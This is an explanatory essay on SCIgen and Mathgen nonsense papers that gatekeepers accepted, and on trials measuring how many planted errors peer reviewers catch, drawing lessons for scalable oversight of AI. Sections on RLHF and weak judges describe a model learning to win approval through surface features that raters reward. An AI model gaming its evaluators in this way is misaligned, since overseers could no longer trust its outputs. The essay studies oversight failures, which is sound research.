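# Computer-generated nonsense accepted by human reviewers, and what it implies for scalable oversight

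## What are gatekeepers, generated nonsense and scalable oversight?

In 2005 the organisers of a computer science conference accepted *Rooter*, a paper whose introduction contains the sentences "We question the need for digital-to-analog converters" and "Our approach turns the knowledge-base communication sledgehammer into a scalpel." Stribling, Aguayo and Krohn, three MIT graduate students, had generated it with SCIgen, a program they built to write random computer science papers, including graphs and citations. Generated nonsense is text that a program produces and that has the form of an argument or report but no meaning as a whole.

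The organisers were acting as gatekeepers, people or committees whose approval a text needs before a journal or conference publishes it, or before anyone uses it. People who rate an AI system's answers or approve its code have a similar role. They too must often judge text that looks competent but that they cannot check in full. We may therefore learn something about supervising AI from episodes like *Rooter*, though how much depends on what the gatekeepers did.

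### How journals and conferences accept papers

A journal editor reads a manuscript first and can reject it without outside review (a "desk rejection"). Otherwise, the editor invites researchers in the same field, usually two or more, to review it. The reviewers assess the manuscript's novelty and soundness, write comments for the authors and recommend acceptance or rejection. The editor makes the decision at a journal, and the chairs of the program committee make it at a conference (*Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering*, 2026). If a paper survives the first round, its authors normally revise it, and the reviewers may read it again. In *A billion-dollar donation*, Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) estimated that editors reject 45 of 100 typical journal submissions at the desk, reject another 25 after review and accept 30, but they called these values speculative.

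Reviewers mostly work unpaid. Aczel and colleagues mention a few exceptions, such as medical journals that pay statistical reviewers, and they knew of no university with an explicit policy on how much time staff should spend reviewing. In the surveys they collected, reviewers said one review took 5 to 8.5 hours, though people tend to overestimate how long they work. At six hours per review, reviewing for journals took about 130 million hours in 2020. Moreno (2026), writing as an editor in *Peer Review at Capacity*, says institutions still treat this labour as "invisible service", while publications bring appointments and funding. *Reviewing manuscripts for scientific journals* cites an analysis of 19 journals that invited more than 180,000 reviewers, of whom over 113,000 did not accept.

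Conferences run the same process on a fixed schedule. In computer science they matter about as much as journals, because organisers publish the accepted papers in proceedings and researchers list them as publications. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, hides authors' names from reviewers and may reject a paper at the desk for breaking its format rules, according to its *Main Track Handbook* (2026). Under the timetable in NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026), reviewers had from 29 May to 25 June to read their papers. Authors saw the reviews on 22 July and had five days to answer. After two weeks of discussion, an area chair, a researcher who handles a batch of papers, summarised the reviews. Decisions went out on 24 September. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) tells area chairs that their judgment in combining the reviews largely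 determines the program.

A conference chair has to decide on papers by a fixed date, even if reviews are missing, whereas a journal editor can wait for a late report. *Rooter* got through because of this deadline. In *Scientific Conference Falls for Gibberish Prank*, Frost (2005) reported for Reuters that none of the three reviewers had answered in time and that the organisers accepted the paper anyway, as "non-reviewed".

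The reviewing load has since grown a great deal. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) counts 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS in 2026, more than three times the 2021 figure, with about three reviewers for each. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) counts 125,048 reviews of 40,458 papers by early November for ICLR 2027, another large machine-learning conference. One paper assumes two hours per review and the other assumes three; at three hours, the first round of ICLR alone would have taken 188 working years. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), a survey of software engineering researchers, found that the most common load was 13 to 24 conference reviews a year, and 14 respondents reported more than 36.

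### Judges who know less than the system

A reviewer usually knows the field about as well as the author does, but someone who judges an AI system may know less about it than the system does. Scalable oversight means methods that let a judge supervise an AI system that knows or can do more than the judge.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two framings of scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues (2016) asked how to make effective use of limited human oversight in training. Bowman and colleagues (2022) asked how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Human supervisors lack time in the first framing and ability in the second. Peer reviewers mostly lack time, while people supervising an advanced AI system can lack both.

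A weak overseer is a human or machine judge that cannot determine alone whether an output is correct. Its verdicts must still separate right outputs from wrong ones better than its own knowledge would allow. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a weak but "aligned" judge (roughly, one that wants the right outcome) evaluates a more powerful system, and this feedback should make the system more aligned. One proposal is debate, in which two instances of a strong model argue for opposite answers and the judge picks a winner. Debate can succeed only if true arguments persuade the judge more reliably than false ones, and Recchia and colleagues cite human biases as a reason to doubt this. The methods remain largely experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that, as of October 2026, there was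 no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such protocols in production.

Feedback matters here because developers train language models on it. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works roughly as follows.

1. Developers take a language model that already writes fluent text and have it produce two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person reads both and picks the better one. The developers collect many such choices.
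3. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each answer a score $r$. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, so equal scores mean 50% and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty usually keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point.

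This procedure doesn't require anyone to know whether an answer is true, and truth affects training only to the extent that it influenced the person's choice in step 2. If raters pick the longer or more confident answer whenever they can't tell which is right, the reward model will give such answers higher scores, and the language model will learn to produce longer, more confident answers. A mistake that raters make consistently therefore becomes part of how the model behaves, while a reviewer's mistake gets one bad paper published.

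Developers can get around this where a program can check the answer, as with a formal proof or code that must pass tests, but a research plan or a literature review is much harder to check this way. Replacing the human rater with another AI model is also common practice, but it does not obviously help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that human labels are expensive and that machine labels can be brittle or open to exploitation.

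SCIgen's makers wanted "to maximize amusement, rather than coherence", according to MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen* page, and the program learns nothing from which papers a committee accepts. When its output gets past a gatekeeper, it is because the output happens to look like a real paper. RLHF, by contrast, selects directly for approval, so a trained model's output might be harder to judge than SCIgen's.

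### Surface features and the counting of errors

A surface feature is a property visible without checking the content, such as fluency, jargon, layout, length or a confident tone. *Rooter* has many, including an abstract, numbered sections, six figures and 22 references, and its graphs look normal at a glance. But one axis gives latency in degrees Celsius, and another gives the time since 1977 in teraflops, a unit of computing speed. Anyone who reads the labels can see that something is wrong, even without knowing much about networks.

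Nonsense is harder to catch in single sentences. In a 2005 column for ACM Queue, Stan Kelly-Bootle noted that a sentence in *Rooter* about comparing throughput on three named operating systems is technically sound. A paper may mean nothing as a whole even if each sentence is acceptable on its own. A puzzled reader may also conclude that the subject is just outside their knowledge.

It is reasonable to take some notice of surface features. When people wrote all papers themselves, fluent use of technical vocabulary took training, so it was some evidence that the author knew the field. It stops being evidence once a program can produce the vocabulary without that knowledge. NeurIPS asks its reviewers to comment thoroughly on a paper's technical content, not just its organisation or grammar.

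Approval of an output that is wrong or meaningless is a false acceptance, and the false acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs that a judge approves. Two other measures describe a checker that flags faults. Recall is the share of real faults that the checker flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real faults. Suppose that a checker reads 100 outputs, 20 of them faulty, and approves whatever it does not flag (the counts are invented):

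| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound outputs | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Recall is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Precision is 12 out of 16, or 75%. The false acceptance rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%, which here equals one minus recall. That relation fails when one text contains several faults. A reviewer who finds two errors out of ten has a recall of 20% but may still correctly reject the paper.

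Any one of these figures can be misleading on its own. The checker in the table gets 88 of 100 verdicts right, but approving every output would get 80 right. Flagging every output would give perfect recall, but only 20% precision. Precision also depends on how common faults are. If the same checker reviewed 1,000 outputs and only 20 were faulty, it should still flag 12 of the faulty ones. At the same false alarm rate (4 in 80), it would also flag 49 of the 980 sound outputs, and precision would drop to about 20%.

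### Why nonsense is a useful test

It is often impossible to tell which verdicts on real papers were wrong because, as Arbuzov and colleagues point out, nobody observes a paper's true quality. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two independent committees review the same sample of papers. In each year, roughly half of the papers that one committee wanted to accept were turned down by the other. Presumably at least one committee erred on many of those papers, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone. If a paper is generated nonsense, the right verdict is certain before anyone reads it, so accepting it is an error, and an experimenter can establish this without a panel of experts.

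A judge can, however, pass this test perfectly by rejecting everything. Kelly-Bootle, in ACM Queue, half-jokingly came close to recommending this when he said he would rather lose a hundred good papers than publish one hoax. In the same column he recalled that a leading journal had rejected a pioneering paper by the mathematician D. E. Littlewood as incomprehensible. A fair test therefore has to include sound papers too. Nonsense is also an easy case. A judge who catches all of it may still miss a wrong number in a paper that otherwise makes sense, and a current language model is more likely to produce that kind of error than gibberish.

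An acceptance alone also doesn't establish where the process failed. If nobody read the text, the gatekeeper needs a procedure that makes someone read it. If someone read it and approved it, more reading of the same kind may not help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes a related distinction for people who check an AI model's claims, with one rate for how often a check passes a false claim and another for how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. According to Frost, the organisers accepted *Rooter* before any review of it had arrived, so its acceptance is poor evidence of whether a careful reader would have noticed anything wrong.

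Cases in which somebody did look at the generated text are more directly relevant to AI oversight. They bear in particular on whether weak overseers judge an output by its appearance when they cannot assess its content and, if so, whether automated checkers correct their mistakes or approve the same bad outputs.

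## Which computer-generated papers were accepted, and did anyone read them?

Gatekeepers have accepted at least a few hundred papers written by SCIgen and similar programs. Only five of these acceptances are documented well enough to suggest whether anyone read the paper, and in none of the five did a reader clearly mistake nonsense for research. How much we can infer about reviewers from this depends on how hard the nonsense is to recognise, and therefore on how the program writes.

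### How SCIgen builds a paper

SCIgen generates papers with a context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing placeholders with phrases until the text is complete. It has no information about what its words mean. Krohn had already used such a grammar to generate high-school essays at SparkNotes, the study-guide site he co-founded. According to MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*, the three students spent a week or two on SCIgen between class projects.

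They wrote about 3,000 rules by hand. *Grammars for Generative Art (Part I)* (2008) quotes a few, with the placeholders in capitals. EVAL_ANALYZE_ONE stands for a remark about experimental results, and the quoted rules offer five ways to replace it. One of them, "operator error alone cannot account for these results", is finished text. Another is "note the heavy tail on the CDF in EXP_FIG, exhibiting DIFFERENT EVAL_MEASUREMENT", which leaves three more placeholders for the program to replace. (A CDF is a curve that gives the share of measurements below each value.)

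The steps below work through the first sentence of *Rooter* as an example. The placeholder names are simplified, but the words that replace them come from the paper.

1. The program starts from the placeholder OPENING and picks a sentence frame at random: "Many PEOPLE would agree that, had it not been for THING, the ACTIVITY of THING might never have occurred."
2. It goes to the list for PEOPLE and picks "physicists".
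3. It replaces the first THING with "congestion control", a term for methods that keep a network from overloading.
4. It replaces ACTIVITY with "evaluation" and the second THING with "web browsers". No placeholders remain, so the sentence is complete and the program moves on to the next one.

The introduction of the paper by Stribling and colleagues opens with the same sentence template as the abstract. Here the program filled in "scholars", "active networks", "simulation" and "Lamport clocks" (a way of ordering events across several computers). Anyone who read the abstract and the next sentence could have noticed the repetition.

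The grammar is context-free because the left-hand side of every rule is a single placeholder. The program can therefore apply a rule wherever that placeholder occurs, whatever the surrounding words. This keeps the sentences grammatical, but it also means nothing connects congestion control with web browsers, or the remark about a heavy tail with the graph it refers to. The sentences still vary widely. If the lists held 10 kinds of people, 50 things and 20 activities (invented numbers), this one frame would give 10 × 50 × 20 × 50 = 500,000 different openings.

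Nate Eldredge, then a postdoctoral mathematician at Cornell, later wrote Mathgen, which does the same for mathematics and produces theorems, proofs and equations.

Most people who have studied this output think a competent reader would recognise it. *Algorithmic Detection of Computer Generated Text* (2010) describes SCIgen papers as practically indistinguishable from human ones until someone who could follow a real paper of that kind tries to understand them. Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble who has catalogued the published ones, called them "quite easy to spot" in Scientific American's *Publishers Withdraw More than 120 Gibberish Science and Engineering Papers*, a 2014 article reprinted from Nature. Both judgments come from people who already knew the papers were generated, so an unsuspecting reviewer with many other papers to read might do worse. But if the judgments are roughly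 right, most acceptances happened because no competent person tried to understand the paper.

A computer-generated paper could be accepted without anyone reading it, either because the journal or conference didn't review submissions or because a reviewer filed a report without reading the paper. The other possibility is that a reviewer read it and was fooled.

### Papers that nobody reviewed

*Rooter* is the best-documented case of the first kind, because the conference organisers called it a "non-reviewed" paper. The students chose the World Multiconference on Systemics, Cybernetics and Informatics (WMSCI) because its organisers kept emailing them to ask for papers. Krohn said the conference was known for "being spammy and having loose standards".

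The students had submitted two papers, and the organisers rejected the second, *The Influence of Probabilistic Methodologies on Networking*, according to MIT News' *Prank research paper makes the grade*. The same program generated both papers, and both were equally meaningless. A reviewer may have read the second one and objected, or the organisers may have rejected it for an unrelated reason. People who retell the story as proof that the conference would accept anything usually leave out the rejection.

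The organisers withdrew the invitation after the hoax became public. By then 165 people had donated about $2,400, according to MIT CSAIL, and the students used the money to hold a session of three randomly generated talks in the conference hotel. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large professional body that publishes conference proceedings, stopped sponsoring WMSCI.

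In August 2008 the Russian scientist Mikhail Gelfand got a translation of *Rooter* into a journal for doctoral candidates. The journal was officially accredited, so candidates could count its papers towards their degrees, and it charged 4,000 roubles for publication. Gelfand was protesting against what he saw as its lack of real peer review. The journal lost its accreditation two weeks later. This case probably belongs with the original *Rooter*, but that is less certain because the description of the journal comes from Gelfand's side.

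### Reviews that did not require reading

Also in 2008, somebody using the name Herbert Schlangemann, borrowed from a Swedish short film, submitted the SCIgen paper *Towards the Simulation of E-commerce* to the International Conference on Computer Science and Software Engineering in Wuhan, China. The organisers accepted it and invited Schlangemann to chair a session based on an invented CV. A footnote in the paper read "This work was supported by the automatic CS Paper Generator", as the blog post *The notion that hackers worldwide interfere with context-free grammar* (2008) pointed out. IEEE put the paper in its online library and removed it after the hoax became public.

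This paper did receive a review comment, which Schlangemann published. The reviewer began by writing that the paper "presents cooperative technology and classical Communication". The abstract begins with recent advances in "cooperative technology and classical communication". The reviewer then praised the authors for identifying important features of "visualization of DHTs" (distributed hash tables, which spread stored data over many computers), a phrase also found in the abstract. The longest sentence of the comment describes a result about an algorithm "by Kumar and Raman" in SCIgen's style and was presumably taken from the body of the paper. In the published comment, the algorithm's running time has an underscore where a Greek letter should be. The letter may have been lost when the reviewer copied and pasted from the paper, or it may have been lost later.

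Only the last sentence of the reviewer's comment contains anything new. It advises the authors to develop their ideas more cogently and connect them with clear transitions. The advice suits a SCIgen paper, but it would also suit most conference papers, and a reviewer could write it without opening the file. So the comment shows that somebody handled the text, or at least copied from it, but gives no sign that they tried to follow the argument.

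In 2009, another IEEE co-sponsored conference in Wuhan accepted Schlangemann's *PlusPug*, a generated paper on local-area networks, for oral presentation. No comparable review comment seems to have been made public, so we can't tell whether anyone read the paper before accepting it.

A later Mathgen case looks similar to the first Schlangemann one. Stefan Friedl, a mathematician at the University of Cologne, submitted *On the uniqueness of prime, Jacobi functors* to the Journal of Algebra and Number Theory Academia. The abstract includes the sentence "Every student is aware that every factor is independent." *Another Mathgen paper accepted* reproduces the referee's report, which contains only praise. The referee found the results original and interesting and the writing good, and wrote that the references "seem adequate".

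The referee mentioned no theorem, definition or symbol from the paper, and could have sent the same report for any submission. A referee persuaded by the mathematics would probably have mentioned some of it, and I would expect at least one question about notation that no mathematician had seen before. It's still possible that the referee read every page and was impressed. The journal also earned money by accepting papers, since it charged authors $20 a page on top of a $300 yearly subscription.

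### A referee who listed the faults

The best-known Mathgen paper is harder to classify. Eldredge looked through his spam email for "the most impressive-sounding journal title", as he put it in Harvey Mudd College's *Alumnus Spoofs Math Journal With Computer-Generated Paper* (2012), and chose Advances in Pure Mathematics. On 3 August 2012 he submitted the paper under the name of Marcie Rathke, a professor at an invented university. Its abstract starts with "Let ρ=A. Is it possible to extend isomorphisms?" and defines neither symbol. The editors accepted it ten days later, as Eldredge announced in *Mathgen paper accepted!* (2012).

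Gizmodo's *Mathematics Journal Approves Paper Filled With Computer-Generated Gibberish Equations* prints the acceptance letter, which lists five flaws. The referee could not find the main idea in the abstract and said the paper was full of unexplained notation. Theorem 2.4, one of the main results, had no proof. Propositions 3.3 and 3.4 needed their proofs spelled out, and the format was wrong.

Eldredge, replying as Rathke, maintained that the proofs of the two propositions were "entirely sufficient", although one read "This is obvious" and the other "This is clear". The editors seem to have been satisfied with this, according to Boing Boing's *Math journal accepts computer-generated nonsense paper* (2012). The paper never appeared because Eldredge did not want to pay the $500 fee or put nonsense into the literature.

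In *Why Marcie Rathke is not Alan Sokal*, Mathgen's author rejects some readers' conclusion that mathematics has become so specialised that mathematicians can't tell real work from gibberish. Mathematicians often can't follow a paper from another specialty, he argues, but they know when they don't understand and aren't ashamed to admit it. He thinks the referee recognised the paper as junk, pointed out why, and recommended it anyway. He blames a business in which publishers collect fees from authors whether or not anyone reads the papers.

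The report supports him to the extent that somebody read the paper closely enough to find a theorem without a proof, which in pure mathematics is reason enough to reject it. It is less certain that the referee thought the paper was junk. The referee asked the author to "indicate the factual meanings" of the notation, which suggests the referee assumed that the notation had meanings and the author had just not given them. If so, the referee mistook nonsense for a badly explained paper, and this is the closest the record comes to showing that a reader was fooled.

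Under either interpretation, reading the paper more closely would not have helped much, because the referee had already found enough to justify a rejection and the editors accepted the paper before seeing any answer to the objections.

### From pranks to padded publication records

All the hoaxers described above revealed what they had done. SCIgen's makers suggested on their website that people send its papers to conferences they suspected of having very low standards. Ten years later, students were still emailing the makers about SCIgen papers they had gotten into conferences. Meanwhile, other SCIgen papers had begun to appear in proceedings without anyone admitting to a hoax.

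In *Duplicate and fake publications in the scientific literature*, Labbé and Labbé (2013) used text-comparison software to look for computer-generated papers and found at least 85 made with SCIgen. They noted that people generally trust paid databases such as IEEE's to guarantee what they sell, and showed that these had taken in fake papers just as free services had. Cyril Labbé told IEEE about 85 of the SCIgen papers shortly before publication and sent it another batch in December 2013.

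By February 2014 the total was above 120 papers, from more than 30 conference proceedings published between 2008 and 2013. IEEE had published over 100 of them. Springer, another large scientific publisher, had published 16 according to Scientific American, or 18 according to some other accounts. Both publishers withdrew the papers.

Most of the conferences took place in China, and most of the named authors had Chinese affiliations. Labbé did not know at the time why anybody had submitted the papers, or whether the named authors were aware of them. When he wrote to authors and editors, few replied. One author said he had been testing the conference. One editor said he had never been the program chair of a conference that listed him in that role. A man listed as an author on the 2013 paper *TIC: a methodology for the construction of e-commerce* told Nature that he first heard of it when the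 conference organisers contacted his university, and that he did not know why his name was on it.

By 2015 Labbé had come to think that academics and students had bought many of the papers to lengthen their publication lists. This fits the pattern better than a long series of pranks, since a prankster gains nothing from a prank that is never revealed. The motive for any single paper, though, is usually a guess.

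Fake papers can also supply citations. Labbé had demonstrated this in April 2010 with Ike Antkare, a fictional scientist for whom he generated 102 SCIgen papers that cited one another. He put them online where Google Scholar would index them. Antkare reached an h-index of 94, which made him the 21st most cited scientist in the world at the time. An author has an h-index of $h$ if $h$ of their papers have at least $h$ citations each. If all 102 papers had cited all the others, each would have had 101 citations and the h-index would have been 101, so Google Scholar counted nearly everything. Google Scholar indexes papers without anyone approving them, so the experiment is not evidence about reviewers, but it does show that a person could gain a high citation ranking from nonsense that no one reads.

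Others used the same method to advance real careers. Cabanac and Labbé (2021), in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, found SCIgen papers whose invented references had been replaced with real ones. The body of such a paper can stay meaningless because citation databases count only the reference list.

They found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers, and estimated that the program had produced 75 of every million papers in information and computing sciences. Publishers had formally retracted 12 and silently removed another 34, but were still distributing the other 197 without any warning, sometimes for a fee.

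If the 120 papers that publishers withdrew in 2014 really did disappear, at most 46 of them can also be among the 243, so the two counts together imply more than 300 published papers. Later screening found a few more. *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022) listed 264 papers from SCIgen, 11 from Mathgen and 4 from a similar program called SBIR.

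The problem extends beyond journals that charge authors. Labbé stressed that the papers in the 2014 batch had all appeared in products that libraries pay for, and he saw little evidence that open-access publishers necessarily review less strictly. *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022) names the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and IEEE among the well-regarded publishers that sold such papers.

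### What the publishers said about review

For nearly all of these papers, the only information about review comes from the publishers, who have given very little. Springer confirmed in 2014 that the proceedings had been peer reviewed. IEEE would not say whether its conferences were supposed to review submissions. It said it had "refined our processes" after Labbé's first report, but he then found the second batch. IEEE removed those papers without giving an explanation on their web pages.

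Springer's answer shows only that the conferences had a review procedure. The Schlangemann paper and Friedl's paper both went through such a procedure too. Without the reports, we can't tell whether Springer's reviewers read the papers, skimmed them or never opened them.

In a well-known case from 2007, Elsevier's Applied Mathematics and Computation accepted a SCIgen paper by students at Sharif University of Technology in Iran. Elsevier removed the paper on learning that it was a joke. Again, no referee's report is available. If one were, this would be one of the most interesting cases, because it involves an established journal from a major publisher.

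In 2021 IOP Publishing, which belongs to a British physics society, retracted five papers that had been generated with SCIgen or Mathgen. They had appeared between 2018 and 2020 in a conference series on earth and environmental science, under titles such as *Newton Categories for a Solvable Element*. An outsider had alerted the publisher. *Publisher retracting five papers because of clear evidence that they were computer-generated* (Retraction Watch, 2021) reports that IOP was investigating why the conference had not noticed during submission and review. One reader commented under the article that a section of one paper appeared to be formatting instructions from a call for papers. Another thought that a competent person would have rejected the mathematical papers from their titles alone. The titles make it hard to believe that a mathematician reviewed the papers, though they don't prove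 that no one opened the files.

The other case is a 2021 IEEE conference paper about "Cash Memory", apparently a misspelling of cache memory. Cabanac and Labbé reported that parts of it seemed to come from SCIgen and that it cited its authors' own work heavily. In Retraction Watch's *These shit comments author of a nonsense paper responds on PubPeer* (2021), one author denied using the program and said the text came from a thesis. In its notice, IEEE cited a "careful and considered review" of the content and a violation of its publication principles, but did not specify the violation or explain how the paper was accepted.

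The cases can be sorted as follows.

| What the gatekeepers did | Cases | Basis for the placement |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 2: *Rooter*; Gelfand's translation | The organisers' own label; the hoaxer's description of the journal |
| Review without reading | 2: Schlangemann (2008); Friedl's Mathgen paper | The wording of the reports |
| Reading and being fooled | 0 clear cases | |
| Reading, listing faults and accepting | 1: the first Mathgen paper | Specific objections in the report |
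| Unknown | At least 240 of the 243 papers counted in 2021, and nearly all of those withdrawn in 2014 | No public reports |

The figure of 240 allows for the possibility that all three SCIgen papers in the upper rows are among the 243.

The row for reviewers who read a paper and were fooled is empty, but that is weak evidence that it never happens. Reviews are normally confidential, and the few we have are public because a hoaxer posted them. Hoaxers mostly chose venues they already despised, where careful reviewers were least likely. Someone who submitted a generated paper to add a publication to their CV had no reason to publish the reviews, even if a careful reviewer had been fooled. So the sample probably overstates how often nobody read the paper, though we can't say by how much.

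### Why no acceptance rate follows

The false acceptance rate for nonsense papers depends on how many were rejected as well as how many were accepted. Nobody has counted the rejections, because a rejected SCIgen paper normally leaves no public trace. These counts of accepted papers therefore can't show how easily nonsense gets through peer review, though people sometimes cite them as if they did.

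The false acceptance rate depends on how many SCIgen papers people submitted, which can't be worked out from the published papers alone. Suppose, for illustration, that the 243 papers found in 2021 were the only ones ever accepted. If people had submitted 300, the false acceptance rate would be 81%, and peer review in these venues would be close to useless against nonsense. If they had submitted 30,000, the rate would be 0.8%, and reviewers would have stopped almost all of them.

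Usage figures for SCIgen don't narrow this down much. MIT News reported in 2015 that the SCIgen website got 600,000 page views a year. If even one view in a thousand led to a submission, that would be 600 papers a year, but nobody knows the real fraction, and most visitors presumably generated papers with their own names on them just for fun.

The estimate of 75 per million is the share of published papers in the field that are nonsense. That share can be tiny even if a submitted nonsense paper is likely to be published, provided few people submit them. So the estimate can't be used to work out a nonsense paper's chance of publication either.

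The number of accepted papers is uncertain too. In 2014 Labbé could not be sure that he had found them all, because he could not automatically download every paper from the subscription databases. A search of the literature also misses papers that organisers or editors accepted but never published, such as *Rooter* and the first Mathgen paper.

Even a complete count of submissions would need careful interpretation, because an author can send a rejected paper to another venue. Suppose that each venue has a 5% chance of accepting a nonsense paper, independently of the others. An author willing to try 20 venues then has a chance of $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, of at least one acceptance. If every author did this, most nonsense papers would be published even though each venue rejected 95% of those it received. An author who knows which venues are careless would need fewer attempts.

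That kind of choice also affects the hoaxes. The SCIgen students submitted two papers to WMSCI, a conference they had picked for its bad reputation, and one was accepted. Eldredge looked for his journal in a spam folder. Their results show that some venues will accept nonsense, which is all they set out to show. To estimate how often peer review in general accepts nonsense, someone would have to choose the venues in advance and count the refusals.

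## What do reviewers miss when they do read a paper, and why?

Medical journals have run tests of peer review that record rejections as well as acceptances. Researchers plant errors in a paper and send it to many reviewers. Unlike a SCIgen paper, the altered paper still makes sense as a whole, so reviewers have to check its content to find anything wrong. In the three best-known trials, reviewers found on average a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In two of the three, more than half of the reviewers still recommended rejection.

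### Three trials in medicine

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a fake paper about a trial in which intravenous propranolol, a heart drug, relieved migraine. The paper contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. They sent it to all 262 reviewers of Annals of Emergency Medicine and got 203 reviews back. On average, the reviewers found about 34% of the major errors. 68% of them did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions, a flaw in the paper as a whole rather than in a detail.

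In the same year, Godlee, Gale and Martyn published *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*. They wanted to know whether reviewers work more carefully when they have to sign their reports or cannot see who wrote the paper. They took a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on a mean of two weaknesses. Neither signing nor blinding made a difference to the number found, and the group means ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1. One group did not know it was in a study. The researchers pooled its results with those of a matching group that did know, and the pooled mean was 1.9, so there is no sign that knowing about the study made reviewers do much better.

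The largest trial also took place at the BMJ. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers, all reports of randomised trials of ways to organise clinical work. The reviewers were unpaid, knew the papers were part of a study and had three weeks for each one. A second analysis of the same trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), covered 607 participants. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about predatory publishers and peer review.

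| Trial | Reviews | Planted errors | Mean found | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major, 13 minor | 34% of the major errors | 8% accept, 34% revise, 59% reject |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 (25%) | Reviewers who could not see the authors' names had about half the odds of recommending rejection |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 major, 5 minor | 2.58 to 3.0 major errors (29% to 33%) | 58% to 70% reject the first paper |

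The range in the last row comes from two groups of participants. Those who dropped out after the first paper were less likely to have recommended rejecting it than those who continued (58% compared with 70%). They had also found fewer major errors, an average of 2.11 compared with 2.67. Most of the small rise from the first paper to the second therefore comes from these participants leaving the trial.

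Reviewers can correctly reject a paper while missing most of its errors, because one serious flaw is reason enough. In the trial by Baxt and colleagues, reviewers who recommended rejection had found 39% of the major errors, those who asked for revision 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance 17%. Schroter and colleagues point out that some reviewers may also stop looking once they have found enough to reject a paper. A recall of 30% may therefore understate how many errors a reviewer could find.

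Low recall does more harm when someone will use the text. Rejecting a paper for one flaw also keeps the other eight out of the journal, but they stay in the text if the author corrects only that one. Even rejection may not keep the flaws out of the literature for long. Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, recalls in a chapter reprinted as CrossFit's *Peer Review* that his predecessor Stephen Lock followed up studies the journal had rejected and found that most had appeared elsewhere and most authors had ignored the reviewers' suggestions.

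### Why three reviewers do not find three times as much

Journals usually ask more than one reviewer, so one may catch an error that another misses. How much this helps depends on whether reviewers miss the same errors. If each reviewer independently had a 29% chance of noticing each of nine errors, three reviewers together would find $1-0.71^3$, or 64%, of them on average, which is almost six.

But some errors are much easier to spot than others. In the BMJ trial, reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a way of assigning patients to groups that could favour one treatment. In all three papers, over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection found it, compared with under 40% of the rest. Reviewers were particularly poor at finding errors related to the context of the study.

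An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that each reviewer has a 70% chance of finding each of three easy errors and an 8% chance of finding each of six hard ones. One reviewer then finds $3 \times 0.7 + 6 \times 0.08 = 2.58$ errors on average, exactly the number in the trial's first paper. Three reviewers together find

$$3(1-0.3^3) + 6(1-0.92^3) \approx 4.2$$

errors, not six. Nearly all of the shortfall is in the hard errors, where a panel of three still misses more than three quarters. Adding reviewers of the same kind mostly produces more people who point out the biased randomisation.

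### What training changed

The BMJ trial mainly tested whether training helped reviewers. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. Another group received a self-teaching package on the same material, and a control group received nothing. On the second paper, two to three months later, the control group found an average of 2.13 major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the self-taught group 3.14.

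Training helped reviewers find roughly one more of the nine errors, but they still missed about six. On the third paper, about six months after the second, the trained groups were slightly ahead (3.18 and 3.37, against 2.71), but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Schroter and colleagues adjusted for each reviewer's initial score. The control group's score rose by 0.58 between the second and third papers without any training, presumably because the errors in the third were easier to see. That rise is more than half the size of the training effect.

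The change in recommendations lasted longer. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the controls, and the self-taught group kept a similar lead on the third. All three papers deserved rejection and the trial included no sound ones, so the higher rejection rates could mean either that reviewers had become better at judging papers or that they had simply become harsher.

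Other trials of training have been no more encouraging. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training did not improve the quality of reports, though the results varied a lot between studies. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies and concluded that training "may slightly improve" reviewers' ability to detect errors.

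### One review in 79

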